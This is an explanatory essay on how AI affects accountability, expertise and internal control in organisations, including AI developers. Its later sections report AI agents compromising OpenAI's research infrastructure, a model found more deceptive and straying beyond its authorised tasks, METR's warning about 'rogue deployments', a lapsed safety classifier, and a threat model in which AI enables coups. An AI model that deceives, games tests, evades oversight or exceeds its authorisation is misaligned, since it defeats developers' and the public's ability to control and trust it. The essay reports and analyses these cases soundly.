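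That case did not concern AI, but an executive who relies on an AI vendor's assurances would face much the same question. The reasonable-steps test also avoids the excessive demand in Shabad's first premise. An executive should know how often the system wrongly refuses people and what happens when they complain, but she need not have understood the electrician's application.

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes someone doing the job properly. Diana, a senior bank manager in Kuala Lumpur, answers to regulators for a lending model's mistakes. She questions the model, flags suspect results and takes charge of correcting them. If the technology department could ignore her corrections, she would be another crumple zone, blamed for mistakes she had no power to fix.

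Another proposal splits the work among an assistant that prepares it, a reviewer who checks it and an attestor who formally accepts it and answers for it. *Responsible AI and Algorithmic Adoption in Methodology Development for National Statistical Offices* (2026) recommends a similar split for government statisticians, in which an AI assistant writes code and runs simulations, an auditor checks the results against something the assistant did not produce, and a human methodologist keeps the independent judgement. According to the paper, the auditor is the role that organisations most often skip.

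The attestor's signature is meaningful only if a record supports it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical work, requires an identified and authorised person to accept or reject what AI produces, and to record the reasons and the AI's role. It describes governance but does not settle legal liability.

At the bank, the AI system could draft the assessment, a reviewer could compare it with the electrician's statements and ask her about the spring, and a credit manager could sign the decision and give reasons. With 20,000 refusals a month, the manager could not sign each one this way. The manager could instead attest to the rules, the error rate and a checked sample, and sign individual decisions when applicants dispute them. The electrician would then get an answer from someone who had read her file and could still approve the loan.

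## What happens to expertise and dissent when AI replaces staff work?

The credit manager can judge the electrician's file because she spent years assessing loans herself. If an AI system takes over that work, her skill may fade, and fewer juniors will learn enough to replace her. The bank will also employ fewer people who see its decisions and might object to them. These losses build up over years, so a review of any single loan will not reveal them.

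### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators lose skill in automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the old job because something unusual has gone wrong and the operator has had less practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but one who has only watched for a long time may overshoot and have to correct that mistake as well as the original fault.

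Knowledge fades in the same way. People recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would almost never get to practise.

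Some of this applies less to offices. A plant operator may have seconds to act, whereas a finance manager can put a puzzling invoice aside and ask a colleague tomorrow, though she still has to recognise that it is puzzling. Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator. Similarly, the finance manager could handle a few invoices a week from start to finish without the agent.

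### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

Recent experiments with programmers test part of Bainbridge's argument. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

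The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably helped them learn. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all 26 people in it finished and four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

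How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four people who left all the writing to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may just have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks and measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

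People also find it easier to check something they wrote themselves. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 people wrote one short program alone and another with AI. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a third that the participants had never seen.

| Program | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
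|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

AI saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of checking, which is worthwhile unless the extra missed errors have serious consequences. But the programs were very short, and people checked them in the same session. A team whose agents write all its code may get results closer to those in the bottom row, because nobody on the team knows the code as an author would.

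Managers may not notice that a junior is learning less. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computing students to build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that offered only general snippets. Students with the agent built better games but understood their own code much less well. Among them, those with weak backgrounds submitted code as accurate as that of strong ones, so the code no longer showed who was more skilled. Two people can likewise produce the same AI-assisted work with very different skills, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers. Its results suggest that contests without AI can help tell them apart.

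The wider evidence is less gloomy. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies covering 1,069 people learning to program and found no significant effect on exam results. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small loss or a moderate gain, and three of the studies let students use AI in the exam itself. Students also have lessons and exams that push them to learn, which a new clerk processing invoices may not have.

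Small changes in the design of AI tools may help people keep their skills. In an experiment with 704 people practising fractions, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026) told some participants how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer, and raised their odds of success in a later test without AI by about half. Offering more points for working with less help changed neither. An employer could easily give staff similar feedback, though nobody knows whether it would still work when they face a deadline.

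### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors then worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

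The researchers compared only the examinations without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but in a before-and-after comparison like this, the season or the mix of patients could explain some of it. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had reduced doctors' skills.

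A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
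|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have become less attentive in a way that wears off once they stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also used a different measure, and some of its less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

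Other studies have results closer to Norway's. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, a result that the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats as reassuring. However, doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that among six doctors, those who had trained with AI did better in later work.

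Permanent deskilling of experts therefore looks unproven, but a temporary drop in attention looks plausible. A temporary drop still matters to an office that switches to manual work when its AI supplier fails, because its staff would be out of practice when they had to take over. Colonoscopy is also a mild test of deskilling, because the doctor still does the whole examination and the AI only points out possible polyps, whereas the agent in the accounts office does the clerk's entire job.

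### Where do the next reviewers come from?

Junior staff usually learn to judge work by doing it. A trainee who matches invoices for two years learns what a normal one looks like. Shabad argues that if people do not develop judgement in junior jobs, it will not appear when they reach senior ones. The effect on an organisation takes years to show:

yearly change in senior reviewers = (juniors hired some years ago × share who become senior) − seniors who leave

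Suppose a firm has 20 senior reviewers and two leave each year. Training takes six years and a third of juniors complete it, so the firm has to hire six juniors a year to replace them. If AI lets it hire only three, it saves on salaries immediately, and the number of seniors stays the same for six years. After that, only one junior qualifies each year while two seniors still leave, so ten years later the firm has ten seniors.

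The firm may be fine if AI halves the need for senior reviewers or makes training faster. It could also recruit from competitors, but it will find few candidates if they have cut junior hiring too. Each firm has a reason to let the others pay for training.

Junior hiring seems to have fallen. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13 per cent after 2022, while senior employment held steady or rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10 per cent within six quarters, mostly by hiring less. It is too early to know whether this will produce a shortage of capable senior staff.

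Experienced people also take unwritten knowledge with them when they leave. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI job cuts risk weakening business judgement*, the management scholar Lynn Gribble imagines a lender that checks every refused loan for three things and gains 5 per cent more customers, although nobody has passed on the reason for the check. An AI system that learned only from the written procedures would omit the check. The article also reports that the payments company Klarna cut about 700 jobs, mainly in customer service, and began rehiring after customers became less satisfied with how it handled complex problems. A company can rehire service staff fairly easily, but it may never notice that it has lost a check like the lender's.

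### How many people can one expert supervise?

A manager's span of control is the number of people they supervise. Many executives expect AI to widen it and remove layers of management. Xu and colleagues built an economic model of this, in which workers handle routine problems and pass hard ones to experts. In the model, the span is the number of workers per expert.

The model assumes that AI can handle a certain range of tasks, that it makes convincing mistakes at a rate that does not necessarily fall as that range grows, and that people must spend time checking and correcting its work. People can check only what they understand. The firm then chooses the mix of staff that serves it best.

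Under these assumptions, the span first narrows and later widens. For example, a firm with 60 workers and 6 experts has a span of 10 workers per expert. If AI takes over much of the routine work, the firm might need only 36 workers, but the hard problems still reach the same 6 experts, so the span falls to 6. As AI improves, the remaining workers are more skilled and pass fewer problems upwards. The firm might then need 30 workers and 2 experts, a span of 15. These figures are invented to illustrate the model's pattern. A firm that dismisses its experts early would lose them in the first phase, when it needs the most experts per worker.

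The effect on juniors depends on how the firm uses AI. If AI does the workers' tasks, the firm hires fewer juniors but expects them to know more, because they have to check the AI's output. If AI helps workers do their own tasks, answers their questions or speeds up the experts, the firm can hire people who know less.

The prediction depends on firms checking AI output. A firm that lets it through unread can widen its spans of control straight away. The model also treats knowledge as something a firm can pay for, so it doesn't explain how a new recruit learns to check work she has never done.

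### Staff who object

Employees are also an informal control. They notice odd things, ask awkward questions, refuse instructions and sometimes report wrongdoing. Six people handled the desk purchase in the original office. If the finance manager had invented a supplier, any of them might have asked why no desks had arrived.

If each person has the same chance p of speaking up, whatever the others do, then

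chance that at least one of n people speaks up = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If six people each have a 10 per cent chance of objecting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one objects is 47 per cent. If AI agents take over four of the jobs, it falls to 19 per cent. The real loss may be smaller, since people in a group often leave it to somebody else to complain, or all keep quiet out of fear. It could also be larger, since managers can more easily guess who complained in a team of two.

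Speaking up achieves little if nobody acts on it. At Danske Bank, the trader Howard Wilkinson warned managers about suspicious customers in 2013, but the bank did not act in time, and five years later the money-laundering scandal brought down the chief executive. Shabad notes that a whistleblower later testified to the Danish and European parliaments. If the bank had automated Wilkinson's job, it might have had no such witness.

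Staff can also object for bad reasons. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators may have been protecting their status or wasting money, but they were also keeping in practice, perhaps unintentionally.

An AI agent can also refuse an instruction, and it doesn't risk losing a job by doing so. But a manager can rewrite its instructions or replace it with a model that refuses less often. Ten agents running on one model are also a weaker check than ten clerks, because they tend to miss the same problems.

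### Who gains power inside the organisation?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this argument to an extreme case, the illegal seizure of power. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their work would remove that check, especially if it were loyal to one leader or if only a small group had access to the most capable systems.

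The report is about governments and the developers of very advanced AI, but its reasoning also applies to ordinary companies. A chief executive who wants to hide losses has to persuade accountants to enter false figures. If AI agents keep the accounts, the executive needs only the cooperation of whoever controls the agents' instructions.

That person may not be the chief executive. In the accounts office, it could be a junior technician or the software supplier, so automation may move power to other staff or out of the organisation. Most companies still need many people, and their executives face directors, auditors, lenders and courts they do not control. An agent's log may also make an improper order easier to prove than one given privately in conversation. The argument is strongest where one person can both change the agents' instructions and edit the log.

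### When AI spreads expertise

AI can also give more people the knowledge to question a decision. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had it. UNSW BusinessThink cites an MIT and Stanford study in which AI raised the productivity of customer support staff by 14 per cent, with the largest gains among the less experienced. A clerk who has never read a supply contract could ask AI whether the contract allows a delivery charge, then challenge a manager who approved it.

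People can learn from AI and lose skills at the same time. In the survey behind *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 per cent of practitioners reported significant learning benefits from AI, and the same share named loss of skill as a risk, though these are opinions rather than measurements. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but do not show what they learned. Nobody can yet say which effect is larger across the economy.

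The time AI saves does not automatically become time for judgement. Gribble observes that organisations focused on efficiency tend to expect people to work faster. If the agent saves the finance manager ten hours a week and the company fills those hours with another department's invoices, she has no more time to question any invoice.

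## What is happening inside the companies that build AI?

Few organisations have handed over as much of their own work to AI as the companies that develop it. Mistakes in this work can also do far more damage than an error in an invoice, because a flaw in the code or data behind a new model can become part of a product that millions of people use. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the developer may never detect such a flaw, and that removing it may mean retraining the model.

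These companies also hope to automate AI research. At the extreme, an AI system would design and train its own successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. No company has got that far. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admits in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

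### How much of the work does AI do?

According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The 80 per cent figure is probably too low, because Anthropic cannot trace all the code Claude writes and some of the rest came from other software, not from people. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise exaggerates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

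Other developers report similar shares. Bodkin and colleagues cite Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who said that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. They also cite an interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put his company's share at 80 per cent.

An engineer can let AI write the code and still make every important decision. In August Anthropic published a broader measure, based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude is at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can supervise in this sense without understanding the work.

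By mid-August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's count of their running time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

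Staff also believe they get much more done. When Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, the median answer was that a new model, Mythos Preview, let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects that the real gain was somewhat smaller, and in earlier research people overestimated how much AI helped them. In a survey by METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of the earlier research.

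| Figure | Where it comes from | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Lines that Anthropic can trace | How much of it people read |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development | Anthropic's classification of its own work | Whether the supervisors understood it |
| Agents work 3.1 days per human day at OpenAI | Usage records | How much of the work was useful |
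| AI writes 80% of OpenAI's code and 75% of Google's | Statements by executives | How each company counted |
| Researchers produce 4 times as much with AI | Poll of Anthropic staff | The actual gain |

All of these figures come from companies that sell AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* observes that Anthropic is selling Claude as a productivity revolution while warning that the same trend may need an emergency brake. High automation figures support both the sales pitch and the warning.

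### Who still reads the code?

Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck as staff produce more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. In a test on old changes, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool adds to human checking.

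A reviewer that caught a third of the errors that used to escape would offset only a 1.5-fold rise in output, assuming the fault rate and all the other checks stayed the same. At eight times the output, more than five times as many errors would escape as before. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because the true increase in working software is surely less than eightfold and newer code may have fewer faults. Anthropic did not publish the reviewer's false alarm rate.

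Anthropic has other evidence that Claude's code is improving. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. But another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and models tend to share each other's errors. Many staff also thought Claude's code had reached the quality of human code, though not all agreed.

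Some employees say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and warned that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of the work. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced. Roon thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

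These are only three people out of thousands, and Selsam had a reason to choose striking examples because he was writing a personal statement about AI risk. Still, their accounts carry some weight because engineers seldom volunteer that they don't understand their own work.

A survey from the previous summer suggests the change was recent. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how much of their work they could fully delegate to Claude. More than half said 20 per cent or less, and many said they checked its output closely when the stakes were high. Some already worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise it. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and whose flaw only someone with experience would have recognised.

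By July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said the company had reached the third of his steps of AI adoption, where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only when the system flags a problem. On the fourth step, which he said Anthropic was pushing towards, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude starts most of them. As in the food-assistance simulation described earlier, people who step in only for flagged problems never see the errors that the system fails to flag.

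OpenAI's records show that people still intervene. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human correction. Bodkin and colleagues object that a researcher may intervene because the result looks wrong, without having read any of the code. They found that no leading developer publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce. In the open-source projects they studied, human comments per line of code halved, but this is a rough substitute for such figures because a company's private code may get more or less review than open-source code.

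Colleagues also see less of each other's work. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for people with faulty experiments, and one team has dropped the sessions to work on other improvements. As OpenAI says, this removes a bottleneck. But a colleague who helps to fix an experiment may also notice that the experiment itself is a bad one, and colleagues lose that chance when an agent fixes the fault instead.

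### Why METR found Anthropic's safety case inadequate

In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR examined that argument and unpublished material from the company. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence did not adequately support it.

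Anthropic could no longer rely on most of its tests of how well a model works alone, because its models had reached the top of the scale. Instead, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, which is not very low, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported unanimous agreement that the threshold was out of reach. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any number.

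Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up only with those five, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that the company had pressed anyone hard. Even so, the procedure could correct mistakes in only one direction, because Anthropic would not have followed up with an employee who had wrongly ticked "unlikely".

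Anthropic wrote that none of the participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly. In its reply to METR, the company said that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and updated its review on that basis. The correction did not address the wording of the survey, in which Anthropic told staff that the survey would help to rule out a higher risk level and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

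METR also disputed the threshold itself. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research. But if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use is available only for models that have been released. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported.

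### What evaluators can see and what they can publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for its next assessment, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on staffing, computing power and benchmark scores. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

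METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the scores. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. These estimates are better evidence than a staff poll because they come from an outsider, but they measure the speed of research, not how well anyone controls it.

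The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing in general terms.

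The redactions matter because a company's public and private accounts can differ. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that exceeding a factor of 2 "seems plausible". METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible, but it left readers with more certainty than the company had.

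METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared alongside the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Nobody knows how much research speeds up when researchers become more productive, so it is hard to say how close a company is to doubling its pace. Anthropic had estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly 40-fold, about ten times the increase it had observed, to double overall progress. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a roughly fivefold rise would be enough.

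Amdahl's law, used earlier for software teams, shows that a small difference in assumptions can produce such a disagreement. If the work that AI speeds up takes 51.3 per cent of research time, that work must become about 40 times faster to double the pace of research. If it takes 62.5 per cent, five times faster is enough. The two shares differ by only about 11 percentage points, so a threshold based on such an estimate gives a rather imprecise warning.

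Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to go further and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic wants governments to require it. Keeping the promise would mean placing fewer restrictions on evaluators than METR faced during its stay. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. During the earlier review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not and redacted nothing.

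In Bovens's terms, an evaluator like METR is a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement but cannot impose consequences. Governments, customers and investors can impose consequences, but they see only what the company lets the evaluator publish. Bodkin and colleagues add that neither company has promised to test whether staff understand their own systems.

### Have companies stopped when their controls required it?

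OpenAI has paused parts of its work at least twice. In July 2026 it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Some other work resumed sooner under stronger controls.

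This was a detective control, since the agents had already got in, but it led to a costly correction of the kind many organisations avoid. The danger arose before any release, so rules that apply only at product launch would not have covered it. METR had warned of something similar that spring, after gaining access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. It did not report that any had done so.

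OpenAI's figures also show how a restriction can move work elsewhere. On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined the model to more secure research environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2 per cent. The restriction may well have made Astra safer to work with, but it barely slowed research as a whole.

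The second stop came just before a release, when OpenAI abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

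This is the clearest case of a preventive control working at an AI developer, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch. But OpenAI itself wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. In November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Outsiders have little way to tell how much the company fixed the problem and how much it made a model that was better at passing the tests.

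Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous material, had a gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and its rating for known chemical and biological threats worsened as a result. It also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Publishing such findings makes a company more accountable than hiding them would, but Anthropic had relied on incomplete protection for most of a year.

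### How competition affects these decisions

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that by late November, many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. These accounts are testimony rather than a measurement of risk, but the employees have seen models that outsiders have not.

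An invented example shows why a company might go ahead despite such doubts. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 4 to 2 per cent. The accident would cost the public $50 billion, of which the company would have to pay $5 billion. The extra month is therefore worth $1 billion to the public but only $100 million to the company. If a rival launches in the meantime and takes $500 million of business, the company loses by waiting. It would gain if all its rivals waited too and the delay cost it only $50 million.

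So competition makes caution more expensive for the company, and limited liability reduces how much the company gains from it. An agreement among rivals would deal with the competition but not fully with the effect of limited liability, because the company would still refuse any delay that cost it more than $100 million, however much the public stood to gain.

Anthropic argues for an agreement in its June report. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did too and each could verify that the others had stopped. It argues that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in front, and could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Verification would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that cheated might take the lead.

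The argument has force, but a company can use it to justify almost any launch, because some rival might always be less careful. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, when it called for the option of a pause. OpenAI's two stops show that a company can hold back on its own, at least for a few weeks.

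Rivalry can improve control. Once Anthropic or OpenAI has promised evaluators close access, the other looks worse if it refuses. Both have now made that promise, which Bodkin and colleagues see as a sign of competitive pressure towards safety. But Anthropic also withheld much of METR's evidence because of rivalry.

Staff at both companies have debated keeping future models for internal use only, according to Axios. This would protect customers from a model's mistakes and still let the company use it to speed up research. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company's own code and experiments would still depend on it, and evaluators would lose the months of public use that helped METR judge Opus 4.6.

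## How do internal control frameworks apply to AI?

OpenAI set and applied its own standard when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but an ordinary company that uses AI can start from controls others have written. COSO, whose five components of internal control appeared in the earlier restaurant example, has written an unusually detailed set for office work.

In February 2026 COSO published guidance on applying the components and 17 principles of its 2013 internal control framework to generative AI. According to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), the guidance does not update the framework or list every risk or control. A company therefore cannot show that it is in control by ticking off COSO's examples.

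### Outputs as claims

An accounting program that multiplies eleven desks by £400 gives the same total every time, but a generative model produces a probable answer, which can be wrong even when it sounds certain. COSO therefore tells organisations to treat a generative model's outputs as claims that need validation. In the accounts office, the agent's output "twelve desks arrived" is a claim to check against the delivery note.

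COSO bases its controls on four other features of generative AI. Models, instructions and reference documents change often. Automation multiplies errors as well as good work. Almost anyone can start using the tools, with or without permission. Finally, AI can help to check AI, for example when a company compares the answers of several independent models. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which makes this check less reliable.

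COSO also wants organisations to ask whether they need generative AI at all. Where fixed rules can do a job, they may do it more reliably.

### Eight types of use

COSO sorts uses of AI by what the system does, because product names change quickly. The examples in the second column below are invented.

| What the AI does | Example in an accounts office | What can go wrong | A control COSO suggests |
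|---|---|---|---|
| Reads incoming data | Takes the quantity from a scanned invoice | It misreads a poor scan | A person checks low-confidence readings |
| Cleans and combines data | Puts suppliers' price lists into one format | It drops a column | Compare the data before and after |
| Processes and reconciles transactions | Matches payments to the ledger | It posts wrong matches in bulk | Repeat some reconciliations by hand |
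| Runs a workflow | Sends each invoice to an approver | It picks the person who prepared the invoice | Simulate new routing rules before using them |
| Forecasts and advises | Predicts next month's cash | It uses old payment terms | Compare forecasts with results |
| Looks for anomalies | Searches for duplicate bills | Staff get too many alerts and ignore them | Adjust the alert level using past cases |
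| Finds and summarises information | Summarises a supply contract | It leaves out a clause | Require citations and check that sources are current |
| Works with a person through chat | Drafts a reply to a supplier | The draft reveals confidential prices | Filter sensitive details and verify drafts |

The agent that paid for the desks does at least three of these jobs: it reads the invoice, matches it and passes the payment on. KPMG advises companies to look at the whole process as well as each use, because errors can arise when information moves between steps. Suppose the agent reads a smudged "11" as "12" and marks the reading as doubtful. If the matching step receives the number without the warning, each step may pass its own test and the office may still pay for a desk it never received.

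### What the five components require

For the control environment, COSO recommends that every AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for its results. Owners and reviewers need training suited to their roles. COSO also suggests that performance targets cover accuracy and respect for controls as well as AI adoption. If targets measure only adoption, a manager can earn a bonus for rolling out a tool that nobody checks. The board should be able to challenge management's assumptions, ask for independent validation and order corrections.

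Risk assessment begins with "what if" questions about each use, such as what would happen if a supplier redesigned its invoices. The owner repeats the assessment whenever the model, its instructions or its data sources change, ideally before the change affects any work. According to COSO, these changes include those that a vendor makes.

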